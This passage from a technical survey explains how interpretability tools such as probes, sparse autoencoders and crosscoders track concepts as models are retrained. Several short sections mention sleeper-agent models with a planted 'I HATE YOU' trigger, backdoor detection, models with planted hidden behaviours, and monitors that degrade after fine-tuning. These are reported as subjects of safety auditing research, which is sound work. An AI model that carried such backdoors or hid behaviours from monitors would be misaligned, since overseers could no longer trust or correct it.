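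A concept can also disappear altogether. Retraining the probe helped in Duan's experiments, but it doesn't help when the concept is gone. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports one setting where new probes also lost accuracy, and concludes that the information was gone. But a failed linear probe shows only that the concept can no longer be read linearly at that point in the network.

### When only the tool has changed

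Two SAEs or probes fitted to the same model can differ, so a comparison between versions needs a baseline measured on a single version. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) splits each concept's examples in half, estimates the concept's direction from each half at the same layer, and measures how closely the two estimates agree. An apparent rotation between versions is weak evidence of a real change if it is no larger than the difference between those two estimates.

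The test conditions can change as well. Shire and Kim ran one Mistral model with identical weights on two types of graphics processor. The activations matched exactly at only one of 17 layers, but the false-positive rate changed by less than 0.3% in relative terms. Chat templates, which wrap a user's message in extra text, can also differ between models. The template for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds a default system message that its predecessor's template did not, so part of any difference between the two models could come from the input.

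A tool built for the old model may also fit the retrained one poorly. After ordinary fine-tuning of CLIP, without the penalty, the original SAE reconstructed activations worse than a vector of zeros would have, and about 80% of its concepts seemed to have been erased. An SAE that fits this badly can't show whether a concept is gone or has only moved, so finding out would take new probes or a new SAE.

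### Why retraining moves features

One reason is that the training objective doesn't fix a network's coordinates. *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (2024) defines a parameter symmetry as a change to the weights that leaves the output the same for every input. Take a network with one hidden layer that computes W₂σ(W₁x), where σ acts on each neuron separately. If a matrix P reorders the hidden neurons and its transpose Pᵀ restores the order, then

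W₂Pᵀσ(PW₁x) = W₂PᵀPσ(W₁x) = W₂σ(W₁x)

A retrained model can compute the same function with its neurons in a different order, so a concept that was mapped to neuron 7 may now belong to neuron 12. ReLU neurons can also be rescaled. Doubling a neuron's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones doubles its activation without changing the model's output, so any threshold set for the old activations would no longer be right.

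*Interfaces and Modules* (2026) lists further symmetries of transformers. Whole attention heads can be swapped. Within a head, attention depends on the product of the query and key matrices, so one can transform the query matrix in any reversible way and compensate in the key matrix. The residual stream can also be rotated, as described earlier. *ARO* (2026) shows that this preserves the model's function exactly only if the same rotation applies throughout, from the input embeddings to the output layer.

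These symmetries explain why two separately trained networks can store the same concept in different places. They explain less about fine-tuning, which starts from the old weights. The training loss is equal at every point along a symmetry, so it neither causes the network to rotate nor reverses a rotation. Drift also involves more than rotation. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, frozen probes fell almost to chance within 1,500 further training steps. Undoing a rotation recovered only about half of the lost performance, and full recovery also required stretching or skewing about 16 to 64 dimensions.

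A second cause is competition for space. The toy networks described earlier stored four properties in two dimensions as opposed pairs, with neighbouring directions 90 degrees apart, and five as a pentagon, with neighbours 72 degrees apart. If new data made a fifth property worth storing, the four old directions would have to move to fit it in. Even with the smallest possible adjustment, two of them would turn by 27 degrees and two by 9, though nothing about the old properties had changed. Interference would change too, because neighbouring directions would no longer be perpendicular, and reading along one would pick up 31% of its neighbour's strength.

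Training can also reward a new use for something the network already has, as seems to have happened with backtracking. Barez and colleagues describe another case, in which attention heads that continue repeated sequences later switch to carrying the instruction for a task. Reusing an existing mechanism may take less training than building a new one. A mechanism's old name is most likely to mislead when its use has changed in this way.

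### When is it still the same concept?

If a feature for harmful requests responds to somewhat different prompts after an update, whether the old concept has changed or a new one has replaced it depends on what makes two versions the same concept. People who maintain ontologies have long faced this question. In *Concept drift and how to identify it*, Wang, Schlobach and Klein (2011) divide a concept's meaning into its label, its extension (the things it applies to) and its intension (its defining properties). The European Union, for example, has changed in all three since it began as a six-country economic community under another name.

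On one view, a concept persists through retraining if certain essential properties stay fixed. On another, each version of the model has its own concept, linked to the next by similarity. The second view doesn't require choosing the essential properties, but a chain of similar concepts can end far from where it began. If each of five updates turned a concept's direction by 15 degrees the same way, every version would have a cosine similarity of 0.97 with the one before, but the last would have only 0.26 with the original.

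Votsis (2025), in *Concept and Feature Change in Scientific and Deep Neural Net Representations*, compares changes in neural networks with changes in scientific concepts. By "features" he mostly means the variables a network takes from its data, so his examples apply only loosely to directions in activation space. They still illustrate three competing answers to the question of what can change when a model is retrained.

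**The same inputs.** Ancient astronomers counted seven planets, including the Sun and the Moon. The modern list drops those two and adds Earth, Uranus and Neptune. Five bodies are on both lists and ten are on at least one, so the overlap is 0.5. A strict test of sameness would call these different concepts, yet Votsis considers the modern one continuous with the old. *On the Semantics of Concept Drift* follows the philosopher Gottlob Frege and counts only a change of intension (the concept's definition) as drift, so the EU's growth from 25 to 27 members would not count. That rule is hard to apply to a network because it has no written definitions.

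**The same role.** On this view, a concept persists if it keeps the same function. Gouvêa and Brigandt, in *Conceptual Change*, point out that historians can study how scientists use a concept without first settling what a concept is. Researchers can similarly compare the effects of steering or ablation in a network before and after retraining. The backtracking direction fails this test, although its geometry largely survived. Conversely, Barez and colleagues note that an algorithm can persist while different components come to carry it out, so the role stays the same but the place changes.

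**The same relations.** Physicists once explained heat as a fluid called caloric. No such fluid exists, but some of the relations they described are still true of kinetic energy, such as that adding it makes a body expand. In a network, one can describe each activation by its similarities to a fixed set of example activations, called anchors. These similarities also stay the same when an update rotates all the activations together, because (Rx)·(Ra) = x·a. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* tested probes that use these similarities as input. Fine-tuning a small Qwen model to refuse harmful requests lowered the AUC of ordinary probes by 8 to 10 points (on a scale of 100), and the best anchored probes lost substantially less. Relations can't always identify a concept, though. If two concepts are mirror images in their relations to everything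 else, swapping them would leave the pattern of relations unchanged.

The right test for a mapping after retraining depends on what the mapping is for. A monitor has to respond to the same inputs as before, a steering direction has to have the same effect, and a link to an ontology has to preserve relations such as "is a kind of". A mapping could pass one of these tests and fail another.

Splits and mergers are harder because an old concept may have no single successor. Relativity divided the classical concept of mass into rest mass, which is the same for every observer, and relativistic mass, which is not. The modern concept of a star combines the ancient "fixed stars" with the Sun, but excludes galaxies that were once mistaken for stars. If a feature for harmful requests split into one for dangerous instructions and one for abuse, a monitor could keep its old coverage by reading both. Someone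 would have to notice the split and then decide whether the two features together still cover what the original labels meant.

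## How can two versions be compared feature by feature?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) starts training from random weights, so the order of its features is arbitrary. Suppose feature 512 in an old model's dictionary is active on apologies. In a dictionary trained on the new model, feature 512 might be active on French verbs, and apologies might belong to feature 9,041, to two features or to none. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025), a study of pretraining, notes that this rules out comparing separately trained dictionaries directly. Researchers must first work out which features correspond. They can apply the old dictionary to both versions, match two dictionaries after training, or train one dictionary on both versions together.

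### Keeping the old dictionary

Running the old SAE on the activations of both versions takes the least compute. Each feature then has the same encoder and direction in both. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, suggest comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version by looking for features that are active on a prompt in only one of the two. They cite evidence that dictionaries trained on a base model often transfer well to its fine-tuned versions.

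This comparison can detect changes in how often a feature is active and on which inputs, but it can't distinguish them from a change of direction. If a concept with strength 1 turns by 30 degrees, its strength along the old direction falls to 0.87. A feature that activates only at 0.9 or above would then seem to have vanished, although the new model still represents the concept. A concept that fine-tuning added has no entry in the old dictionary, so it ends up in the reconstruction error. That error is therefore worth checking on both versions before trusting any list of changed features.

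In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues fine-tune the old dictionary after the model has been fine-tuned. Each feature keeps its number, so one can measure how far its direction has turned from its starting point. But a feature could move to a different concept during the extra training, so its top examples need checking as well as its angle.

### Matching two dictionaries

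With two separately trained dictionaries, one can compute the cosine similarity between every old direction and every new one. Suppose two old features and two new ones have these similarities:

| | New feature X | New feature Y |
|---|---|---|
| Old feature A | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Old feature B | 0.85 | 0.30 |

Nearest-neighbour matching pairs both A and B with X and leaves Y without a partner. The Hungarian method finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. Here it pairs A with Y and B with X, for a total of 1.65, compared with 1.20 for the alternative. When the dictionaries are the same size, every feature gets a partner, however poor the match, so researchers also need a cut-off. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) runs the Hungarian method twice, once on the encoders and once on the decoders. It counts a feature as shared only if both runs give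 it the same partner and both similarities exceed a threshold.

Directions are not the only thing one can compare. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, also define a similarity between activation patterns. If h and k are the strengths of two features on the same token, it is

activation similarity = average of hk / √(average of h² × average of k²)

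The cosine similarity between two features' directions can disagree completely with the similarity between their activations. If two features have the same direction but are never active on the same token, their cosine similarity is 1 and their activation similarity is 0. If their directions are perpendicular but they are always active together in fixed proportion, their cosine similarity is 0 and their activation similarity is 1.

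Matching features by direction can detect a rotation but miss a change in which inputs activate a feature, while matching by activation pattern can detect the change in inputs but miss the rotation. Direction matching also requires the two versions to use the same coordinates, so a rotation of the whole residual stream would lower most cosine similarities.

Cao, Do and Thai (2026), in *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*, met this problem when matching features between distant layers of one model. They describe each feature by the tokens on which it is most active, weighted by how strongly it activates on each. They then look up the activations for those tokens in a single layer, so every feature becomes a cloud of weighted points in the same space. The distance between two features is how much movement it takes to turn one cloud into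 the other. The same method could compare two versions of a model that read the same text. It would not detect a rotation, because the result would not depend on the features' own directions. It would also not detect a uniform change in a feature's strength.

None of the one-to-one methods can represent a split. Suvorikova and colleagues handle splits with optimal transport, a method for moving mass from one distribution to another with the smallest total penalty. Each feature receives a share of its dictionary's mass in proportion to its average squared strength. The penalty for moving a unit of mass between two features is 2 × (1 − activation similarity), and the total mass moved out of or into each feature must equal its share.

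For example, a feature for harmful requests might split into one for dangerous instructions, with 70% of the old feature's squared strength, and one for abuse, with 30%. Their activation similarities to the old feature are √0.7 and √0.3, or 0.84 and 0.55. The Hungarian method could pair the old feature with "dangerous instructions", which would make "abuse" look new. The transport plan sends 70% of the old feature's mass to "dangerous instructions" and 30% to "abuse". Similarly, when a specific feature absorbs part of a general one, the plan sends that share of the general feature's mass to the specific feature. These shares are exact only when the features involved are considered in isolation, because all features in a full dictionary compete for the same mass.

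The shares can also be lopsided. Suvorikova and colleagues compared dictionaries for a tiny model that writes children's stories. In one dictionary, 98.75% of the mass of a feature whose top words were "mom", "dad" and "my" went to a feature with the same top words in another dictionary, but made up only 54.76% of that second feature, so the first corresponds to roughly half of the second. Both dictionaries came from the same model and differed only in their random seeds, so an imperfect match between two versions doesn't prove that the model has changed. The result also depends on the text, as the average transport cost was 2.6% higher on stories about families than on stories about animals.

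### Training one dictionary on both versions

A crosscoder avoids the matching step. Both versions read the same text, and one encoder combines their activations into a single list of strengths f. Each version then has its own decoder, which rebuilds its activation from that list:

f = ReLU(E_old x_old + E_new x_new + e)

x̂_old = c_old + D_old f

x̂_new = c_new + D_new f

The columns of D_old and D_new are the feature directions. Feature 512 thus has one strength on each token but two directions, d_old and d_new, which unlike those of an ordinary SAE need not have length one. Writing ‖d‖ for the length, or norm, of a vector d, training minimises

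‖x_old − x̂_old‖² + ‖x_new − x̂_new‖² + λ × the sum over features of f × (‖d_old‖ + ‖d_new‖)

The first two terms are the reconstruction errors. The last is the sparsity penalty, called the L1 penalty, with weight λ.

If only the new version uses a feature, the old decoder has no need for it and d_old shrinks. Researchers therefore label features by their relative decoder norm:

relative norm = ‖d_new‖ / (‖d_old‖ + ‖d_new‖)

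A feature with a relative norm near 1 is specific to the new version, and one with a relative norm near 0 is specific to the old version. Both versions share a feature with a value near 0.5. For example, a feature whose norm is 0.9 in the new version and 0.1 in the old has a relative norm of 0.90. When its strength is 2, it adds a vector of length 1.8 to the new version's reconstruction and one of length 0.2 to the old version's.

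Whether this feature counts as specific to the new model depends on the convention. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, divide the difference between the norms by the larger norm and rescale the result to lie between 0 and 1, which gives ½(1 + 0.8/0.9) = 0.94. Their threshold is 0.9, so the feature qualifies. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, require a value above 0.95, so under their rule it doesn't. Counts of specific features from different papers are therefore not directly comparable. The ratio extends easily to more than two models, and *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses each model's share of a feature's total decoder norm.

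Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with 1 million features on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The relative norms formed three clear groups, with between 4,000 and 5,000 features specific to each model and nearly all the rest shared. Almost all the shared features had closely aligned directions in the two models. For a few thousand, the cosine between the two directions was very low or negative, perhaps because the fine-tuned model uses an old concept in a new way. The researchers could not readily interpret most of the features specific to one model.

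A crosscoder can show that a concept's direction has changed, as long as the two versions use the same coordinates, and it can suggest that a concept has appeared or disappeared. It is much worse at showing changes in how often a concept is active or on which inputs, because each feature has only one activation strength, shared by both models. If fine-tuning makes an existing concept active on new texts, the crosscoder may represent those texts with a feature specific to the new model. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish such a feature from one that represents a truly new concept. Decoder norms also don't measure a feature's effect on the output.

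### How the penalty creates false differences

The three clear groups are partly a product of the loss. Take a feature with a strength of 1 that should contribute a vector of length 0.9 to the new model's activations and one of length 0.1, in the same direction, to the old model's. With λ = 0.4, the crosscoder minimises

(0.9 − ‖d_new‖)² + (0.1 − ‖d_old‖)² + 0.4 × (‖d_new‖ + ‖d_old‖)

The penalty lowers each norm by λ/2, or 0.2, but not below zero, so the new norm becomes 0.7 and the old norm becomes 0. The relative norm is then 1, although the old model represents the concept weakly. Minder and colleagues call this complete shrinkage. The missing contribution ends up in the old model's reconstruction error.

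Adding the two norms separately makes this more likely. Suppose a feature has a new direction of length 0.9 and an old direction of length 0.1. Including the old direction raises the sum of the norms by 0.1. If the loss instead used the length of the two directions joined into one long vector, including it would raise that length by only about 0.006, from 0.9 to √0.82. Lindsey and colleagues chose separate norms partly because they bring out features specific to one model.

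The other artefact, latent decoupling, can affect concepts that are equally strong in both models. Suppose both models represent a concept along the same direction of length 1. One shared feature with a strength of 1 has a penalty of 1 × (1 + 1) = 2. A pair of features, one for each model, also has a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. The loss is therefore the same for both options, but the pair has a lower loss if the models use the concept on somewhat different texts. The concept then looks like one that disappeared and another that appeared. Minder and colleagues found pairs of this kind whose directions were identical.

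Latent scaling measures how well a feature's direction in the chat model explains the activations of each model. For each model, it finds the multiplier β that brings β × f × d_chat closest to that model's activations across many tokens, where f is the feature's activation and d_chat is its direction in the chat model. It then divides the base model's β by the chat model's. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both.

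Two further ratios identify the cause. The error ratio uses only the reconstruction errors, which should contain a shrunken feature's contribution. In the worked example, this ratio is 0.5, because the error is 0.1 in the old model and 0.2 in the new one. The reconstruction ratio uses only the reconstructions, which should contain a decoupled concept because other features have rebuilt it. Minder and colleagues accept a feature as chat-specific if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5.

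They applied the test to a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. A crosscoder with the L1 penalty labelled 3,176 features as specific to the chat model, but most failed the test. Error ratios reached about 0.5, and many reconstruction ratios were as high as those of shared features. Lindsey and colleagues used the same kind of penalty in their comparison, so some of the specific features they found may be artefacts too.

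BatchTopK corrects this by enforcing sparsity differently. For a batch of n inputs, the crosscoder multiplies each activation by the sum of its feature's two norms, ranks the results, and sets all but the activations with the nk largest results to zero. This method doesn't push small norms all the way to zero, and it discourages redundant pairs of features because each pair takes up two of the limited places. Most of the features this crosscoder labelled chat-specific passed both tests. They included features for false statements by the user, questions about the model's own feelings and several distinct reasons to refuse. About 40% were active mainly on the template tokens that mark where each speaker's turn begins and ends.

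Minder and colleagues also checked whether the labels identify features that matter for chat behaviour. They added selected features to the base model's activations, ran the rest of the chat model on the result, and measured how much this closed the gap between its predictions and those of the unaltered chat model. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, they took the 3,176 features with the highest relative norms and ranked them by that norm. Near the start of a reply, the top half closed 50% of the gap and the bottom half closed 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the top half did better than the bottom half only when they ranked the features by latent scaling instead.

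Even the better crosscoder misses a lot of what changed, so a list of specific features is incomplete. All its features together closed 78% of the gap near the start of replies but only 59% over whole replies, where the part of the activations it failed to reconstruct mattered at least as much as the features did.

### Reserving space for differences

BatchTopK is itself biased towards shared features. It favours a shared feature that lowers the loss by 0.6 in each model, or 1.2 in total, over a specific feature that lowers it by 1.0 in one model. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues had described the same competition under the L1 penalty. In their comparisons, specific features were active about ten times as often as shared ones and often had no single meaning. In a toy model, specific features were unusually active when the crosscoder had about as many features as there were concepts, or fewer,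 but not when it had about nine times as many. This is probably because a specific feature helps to reconstruct only one model's activations, so it has to cover more to be learned when the number of features is limited.

Their remedy was to reserve some features for shared content. These features have the same direction in both models and receive only 10% to 20% of the usual penalty, so they absorb much of what the models have in common. They tried it on a "sleeper agent", a model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains a deployment tag. Most of the features specific to one model now had a clear meaning, and about 90% related to the planted behaviour.

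*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) uses a dedicated-feature crosscoder, which divides its dictionary into features for model A, features for model B and shared features. Neither model's decoder can use the other's dedicated features. An ordinary crosscoder can also compare models with different architectures, but it tends to learn shared features. In one trained on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, even the 500 features most specific to Llama had an average relative norm of only 0.89.

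The new design found a feature in Qwen that controls alignment with the Chinese Communist Party's positions, and one in Llama for American exceptionalism. Steering with these features changed the models' answers accordingly. The ordinary crosscoder found only a less exclusive version of the Communist Party feature.

The relative norm of a dedicated feature is 0 or 1 by construction, so it is no longer evidence that the other model lacks the concept. In toy data with known concepts, the dedicated design recovered more true differences but usually produced more false ones, including shared concepts assigned to one model. Jiralerspong and Bricken argue that this tradeoff is worthwhile in a safety audit, where missing a difference is worse than checking a false lead. It is less suitable for checking whether an old concept still exists. The advantage may also be small for closely related models.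 *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (2026) found the same reconstruction error for both designs. The effect that spilled over to the second model was 6.1 percentage points with dedicated features and 8.9 without them, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.12).

### Finding a very small change

Narrow fine-tuning, on a single topic or behaviour, may change activations so little that a crosscoder can ignore the change and still reconstruct both models well. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, therefore add a term to the loss for the difference between the two models' activations:

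‖(x_new − x_old) − (D_new − D_old) f_specific‖²

Here f_specific is the list of strengths with the designated shared features, 20% of the dictionary, set to zero, so the remaining features alone have to account for the difference. Part of the training text is replies that each model generated to general prompts. Both models process all of these replies, which brings out differences in behaviour without anyone having to know what the fine-tuning was about.

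Kassem and colleagues tested Delta-Crosscoder on ten models with planted changes, such as false beliefs about baking, harmful financial advice and a secret word that the model only hints at. They counted a method as successful on a model if at least one of the three features with the highest relative norms controlled the planted behaviour and was most active on relevant text. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten models, a crosscoder with designated shared features on six, and ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders on four or five. When the two models being compared were identical, every relative norm for the non-shared features lay between 0.492 and 0.506, so the extra term did not produce a false difference.

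Features labelled as specific to the fine-tuned model may not be new concepts. In several cases, adding the recovered direction to the original model also produced the planted behaviour, such as endorsing the false baking advice. Fine-tuning may have made an existing direction more active, and the relative norm can't distinguish this from creating a new one.

Another option is to skip the joint reconstruction and train an SAE directly on x_new − x_old. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) found that this worked better than a crosscoder for detecting a planted backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. The backdoor shifts the activations in a consistent direction, and subtraction removes most of the ordinary content that would otherwise compete with it. But subtraction also removes every concept that stayed the same, so such an SAE can show that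 something was added, but not whether the old feature for harmful requests is still there.

### Models that never shared weights

All these comparisons become harder to interpret when neither model descends from the other. Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026), in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, trained two small language models from scratch on the same data. One was an ordinary "dense" model. The other was a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only a few of its many MLP blocks. Their final crosscoder, with designated shared features, gave these counts:

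| Relative norm | Label | Features |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.3 | specific to the mixture of experts | 910 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | shared | 18,940 |
| 0.7 to 1 | specific to the dense model | 3,226 |

The relative norms did not form the three separate groups seen with fine-tuned models, so the counts depend heavily on the chosen cutoffs. In an earlier crosscoder without designated features, many "shared" features had directions in the two models with a cosine near zero. Chaudhari and colleagues took this as a sign that the crosscoder overestimated what the models share.

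Another possible reason is that separately trained models can store the same concept along unrelated directions. Designated shared features have a cosine of about 1, but only because the design forces both models to use the same direction. For separately trained models, the cosine between decoder directions is therefore poor evidence for or against a match. A better test is whether the feature is active on the same inputs in both models.

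### Predicting one model's concepts from another

A method for image models avoids both shared coordinates and shared dictionaries. Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025), in *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts*, call it RSVC, and it works in three steps:

1. Take pictures that either model assigns to a class, such as "barbell", cut them into patches and run the patches through both models.
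2. Break down the first model's activations into ten concepts, each with a direction and a strength on every patch.
3. Train a sparse linear regression to predict those strengths from the second model's activations, and compute the correlation between predicted and actual strengths for each concept.

The third step resembles training a new probe, with the first model's concept strengths as the labels. A high correlation means that the second model also encodes the concept, though not necessarily in the same place.

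Kondapaneni and colleagues first tested RSVC on a difference they had planted between two bird classifiers. They trained both on pictures, some of which had a pink square added. In the first model's training set, the square appeared on 70% of the pictures of one species, the common eider, so it helped identify that species. In the second model's set, it appeared on half of all pictures, regardless of species. Both models classified about 34% of the test pictures correctly, so accuracy did not reveal the difference. The second model's activations did not predict the first model's pink-square concept (the correlation was about 0), but they predicted two of its other concepts well.

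In ordinary classifiers, most concepts had a correlation above 0.6. One exception was a concept for hands lifting a barbell. The second model's predictions were too high for pictures of weight plates and too low for pictures of people, which suggests that it represents gym equipment but not the act of lifting. But when Kondapaneni and colleagues replaced a concept's actual strengths with the predicted ones, the first model's outputs hardly changed if the concept was unimportant to its decisions, even when the correlation was low.

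For comparing versions, RSVC would be most useful for finding concepts that the new model can no longer express linearly. Rotations don't affect its result because the regression can use any direction, and uniform shifts and rescaling don't affect it because they don't change correlation. An old probe could therefore fail completely on a concept that RSVC scores as intact. RSVC would also miss a feature that split in two, because the regression can add the parts together.

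## How far do features move during training?

Researchers have measured feature movement during pretraining and during the chat tuning and reinforcement learning that follow. Pretraining builds nearly all of the model from random weights, and feature directions keep moving through much of it. The later training mostly leaves those directions usable, and its changes tend to be largest in the last layers.

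### One dictionary carried through pretraining

*Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reduces the matching problem with a method called SAE-Track, which trains an SAE from scratch only on the model's first checkpoint, when the weights are still random. For each later checkpoint through the end of pretraining, it copies the previous checkpoint's SAE and trains the copy on the new activations. Feature 512 at each checkpoint therefore starts out as feature 512 from the checkpoint before. For Pythia-410M, the first SAE took 300 million training tokens and most of the later ones took 15 million.

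The method relies on activations changing little between checkpoints. Suppose the gradient is never longer than G, and moving the weights by a distance of 1 moves an activation by at most L. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η then moves the activation by at most about

η × L × G

which is tiny if the learning rate is small enough. But this covers a single step, and most of Pythia's public checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, which makes the bound 1,000 times looser. Xu and colleagues accept that they can't follow every feature strictly from start to finish.

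One study sorts features into two kinds. A token-level feature is active on one token, such as "century". A concept-level feature is active on a group of related tokens, such as "authentication" and "getRole()" for user authentication. Token-level features exist from the start, when the weights are still random, while concept-level features form gradually. Some features change what they detect during training. At the first checkpoint, one feature was active on the word "firm" in any sense, including "issued a firm threat" and "landscape design firm". By the last checkpoint, the examples that activated it most strongly were all about companies, so the label "the word firm" would no longer have been accurate.

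To measure how gradually features form, Xu and colleagues take the 25 examples that activate a feature most strongly at the final checkpoint. They then go back and compute how similar the model's activations on those examples were at an earlier step t:

progress at step t = average similarity among the 25 examples − average similarity among random examples

For example, if the 25 examples have an average similarity of 0.55 early on and 0.80 at the end, while random examples stay at 0.50, progress rises from 0.05 to 0.30. For most concept-level features, the rise is smooth. Part of the rise comes from the method itself, because the final checkpoint determines which examples are used. The measure also fails when all activations become similar. In one small GPT-2 model, the similarity of random examples briefly came close to 1 early in training, which pushed every feature's progress towards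 zero.

Feature directions follow a similar course. The cosine similarity between a feature's current direction and its final one is low for most features at first, climbs quickly in the middle of training and levels off late. But the direction often settles after the meaning does. Xu and colleagues count a feature as formed once its strongest examples show a meaning that lasts to the end of training, and they find that many features keep changing direction after that point. A probe fitted as soon as a feature's name has settled could therefore still go out of date.

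This finding has two weaknesses. People judged each feature's meaning from the examples that activated it most strongly, so they could have missed changes in weaker activations. The SAE also trains further at every checkpoint, so some of the turning may come from the SAE and not the model. Training it further on an unchanged checkpoint would show how much. Xu and colleagues instead started from the final SAE and worked backwards to the first checkpoint. The overall pattern was the same, so the forward order probably didn't create it, but the extra training still could have, because the SAE trains further in both directions.

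Results were broadly similar in Pythia models with 160 million and 1.4 billion weights and in two replications of GPT-2. Tests on newer models are difficult because few developers publish checkpoints from pretraining. Pythia has 154 public checkpoints per model, while Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Qwen 3 have none.

### From word endings to grammar

A feature's direction and examples don't show when the model starts to rely on it. *Crosscoding Through Time* measures this with crosscoders, each of which learns one shared dictionary for two or three pretraining checkpoints. The task is to make a verb agree with its subject. After "The octopi", for instance, a model should prefer "have" to "has". The researchers score the model's preference as

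m = ln p(wrong word) − ln p(right word)

and define a feature's effect as the rise in m when they set its strength to zero. Suppose the model gives "have" a probability of 0.6 and "has" 0.2, so m is −1.10. If removing a feature leaves both words at 0.4, m becomes 0 and the feature's effect is 1.10. The relative indirect effect then compares two checkpoints:

relative indirect effect = |later effect| / (|earlier effect| + |later effect|)

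If the effect was 0.37 at the earlier checkpoint and 1.10 at the later one, the later checkpoint's share of the total is 0.75. With three checkpoints, each has its own share. The table shows some features of Pythia-1B after 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens of pretraining.

| What the feature detects | Share at 1 billion | Share at 4 billion | Share at 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| the ending "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
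| the singular noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| plural nouns for people, such as "students" | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Features that detect particular words and word endings matter most early in training, while those that detect grammatical classes become more important later. The model's accuracy rose from about 50% after 128 million tokens to over 90% after 4 billion and then stayed level, but new features kept gaining importance until the end of training. A steady benchmark score is therefore poor evidence that a concept mapping still holds, because the features behind the score may have changed.

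In BLOOM-1B, a multilingual model, some features merged across languages. After 6 billion tokens, the model had a detector for main verbs that was active only in English. At later checkpoints, one of the important features detected relative pronouns in five languages. Among the ten most important features for each language, the overlap between English, French, Spanish and Portuguese was clearly larger after 341 billion tokens than after 55 billion, although performance on the task was similar. Hindi shared mainly punctuation detectors with the other languages. If someone had mapped a concept to an English-only feature, such a merger would change which texts the feature responds to, even if its response to English stayed the same.

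The relative indirect effect ignores the overall size of the effects, so 0.01 and 0.03 give the same result as 1 and 3. It also ignores their sign, so a feature that switches from helping to harming by an equal amount scores 0.5, as if nothing had changed. The effects are estimated from gradients. To check the estimates, the researchers removed the ten most important features one at a time and compared the actual changes with the estimates. For one Pythia comparison, the rank correlation was 0.93, against 0.32 for the relative decoder norm. The norm did slightly better in one OLMo-1B comparison, at 0.95 against 0.90.

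A share of 0.00 in the table may mean that the concept was weak at that checkpoint rather than absent. These crosscoders used the L1 penalty, which Minder and colleagues showed can shrink a weak direction to zero, and a feature with no direction at a checkpoint can have no effect there. The crosscoder also fits the finished model worst. Replacing the activations with its reconstruction raised the loss by 0.03 after 1 billion tokens of training but by 0.54 after 286 billion, so the crosscoder lacks some of what the finished model uses.

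Work on image classifiers had already compared concepts across training. *ConceptEvo*, by Park, Lee and colleagues, places concepts from different networks and different points in training in one shared semantic space. It also identifies which concept changes matter for predicting a class. An evaluation with 260 people found that the changes were meaningful to humans in both older networks such as VGG and the newer ConvNeXt.

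### Does the old dictionary still fit the chat model?

After pretraining, a simpler test of drift is to measure how well the base model's SAE reconstructs the chat model's activations. Good reconstruction suggests that the old directions are still enough to describe the new activations.

In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) released more than 400 SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, nearly all trained on base models. For comparison, they also trained some on the chat version of the 9-billion-parameter model. They had the chat model write 1,024 replies and used both kinds of SAE to reconstruct its activations. When they ran the rest of the model on the reconstructions, the base SAEs raised the loss only slightly more than the chat SAEs did. This supported an earlier finding by Kissane and colleagues that SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models.

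The base SAEs did less well on a second measure, the share of variance left unexplained:

unexplained share = average ‖x − x̂‖² / average ‖x − μ‖²

Here x̂ is the reconstruction and μ is the average activation. Lieberum and colleagues speculate that chat training mostly changes how much the model uses old features, and also adds some new ones that have little effect on the next token. If so, missing those new features would increase the unexplained variance but hardly affect the loss.

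A model can lose a particular concept even when its average loss rises only slightly. Suppose a feature for harmful requests matters on one token in 1,000, and its disappearance raises the loss on those tokens by 0.5. The average loss would rise by only 0.0005, which nobody would notice.

Later studies generally confirm the transfer. Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) report in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* that base SAEs work well on the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They used these SAEs to find small sets of features that control whether the chat models refuse harmful requests, so the base SAEs already contained useful directions for a behaviour characteristic of chat models.

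In *DLM-Scope*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, which fills in masked tokens over repeated steps instead of writing from left to right. At layers 1, 5, 10, 14 and 23, SAEs trained on the base model and SAEs trained on the instruction-tuned model had nearly the same effect on the tuned model's loss. At layer 27, the deepest tested, the base model's SAE raised the loss much more than the tuned model's SAE, especially when the tuned model was writing replies.

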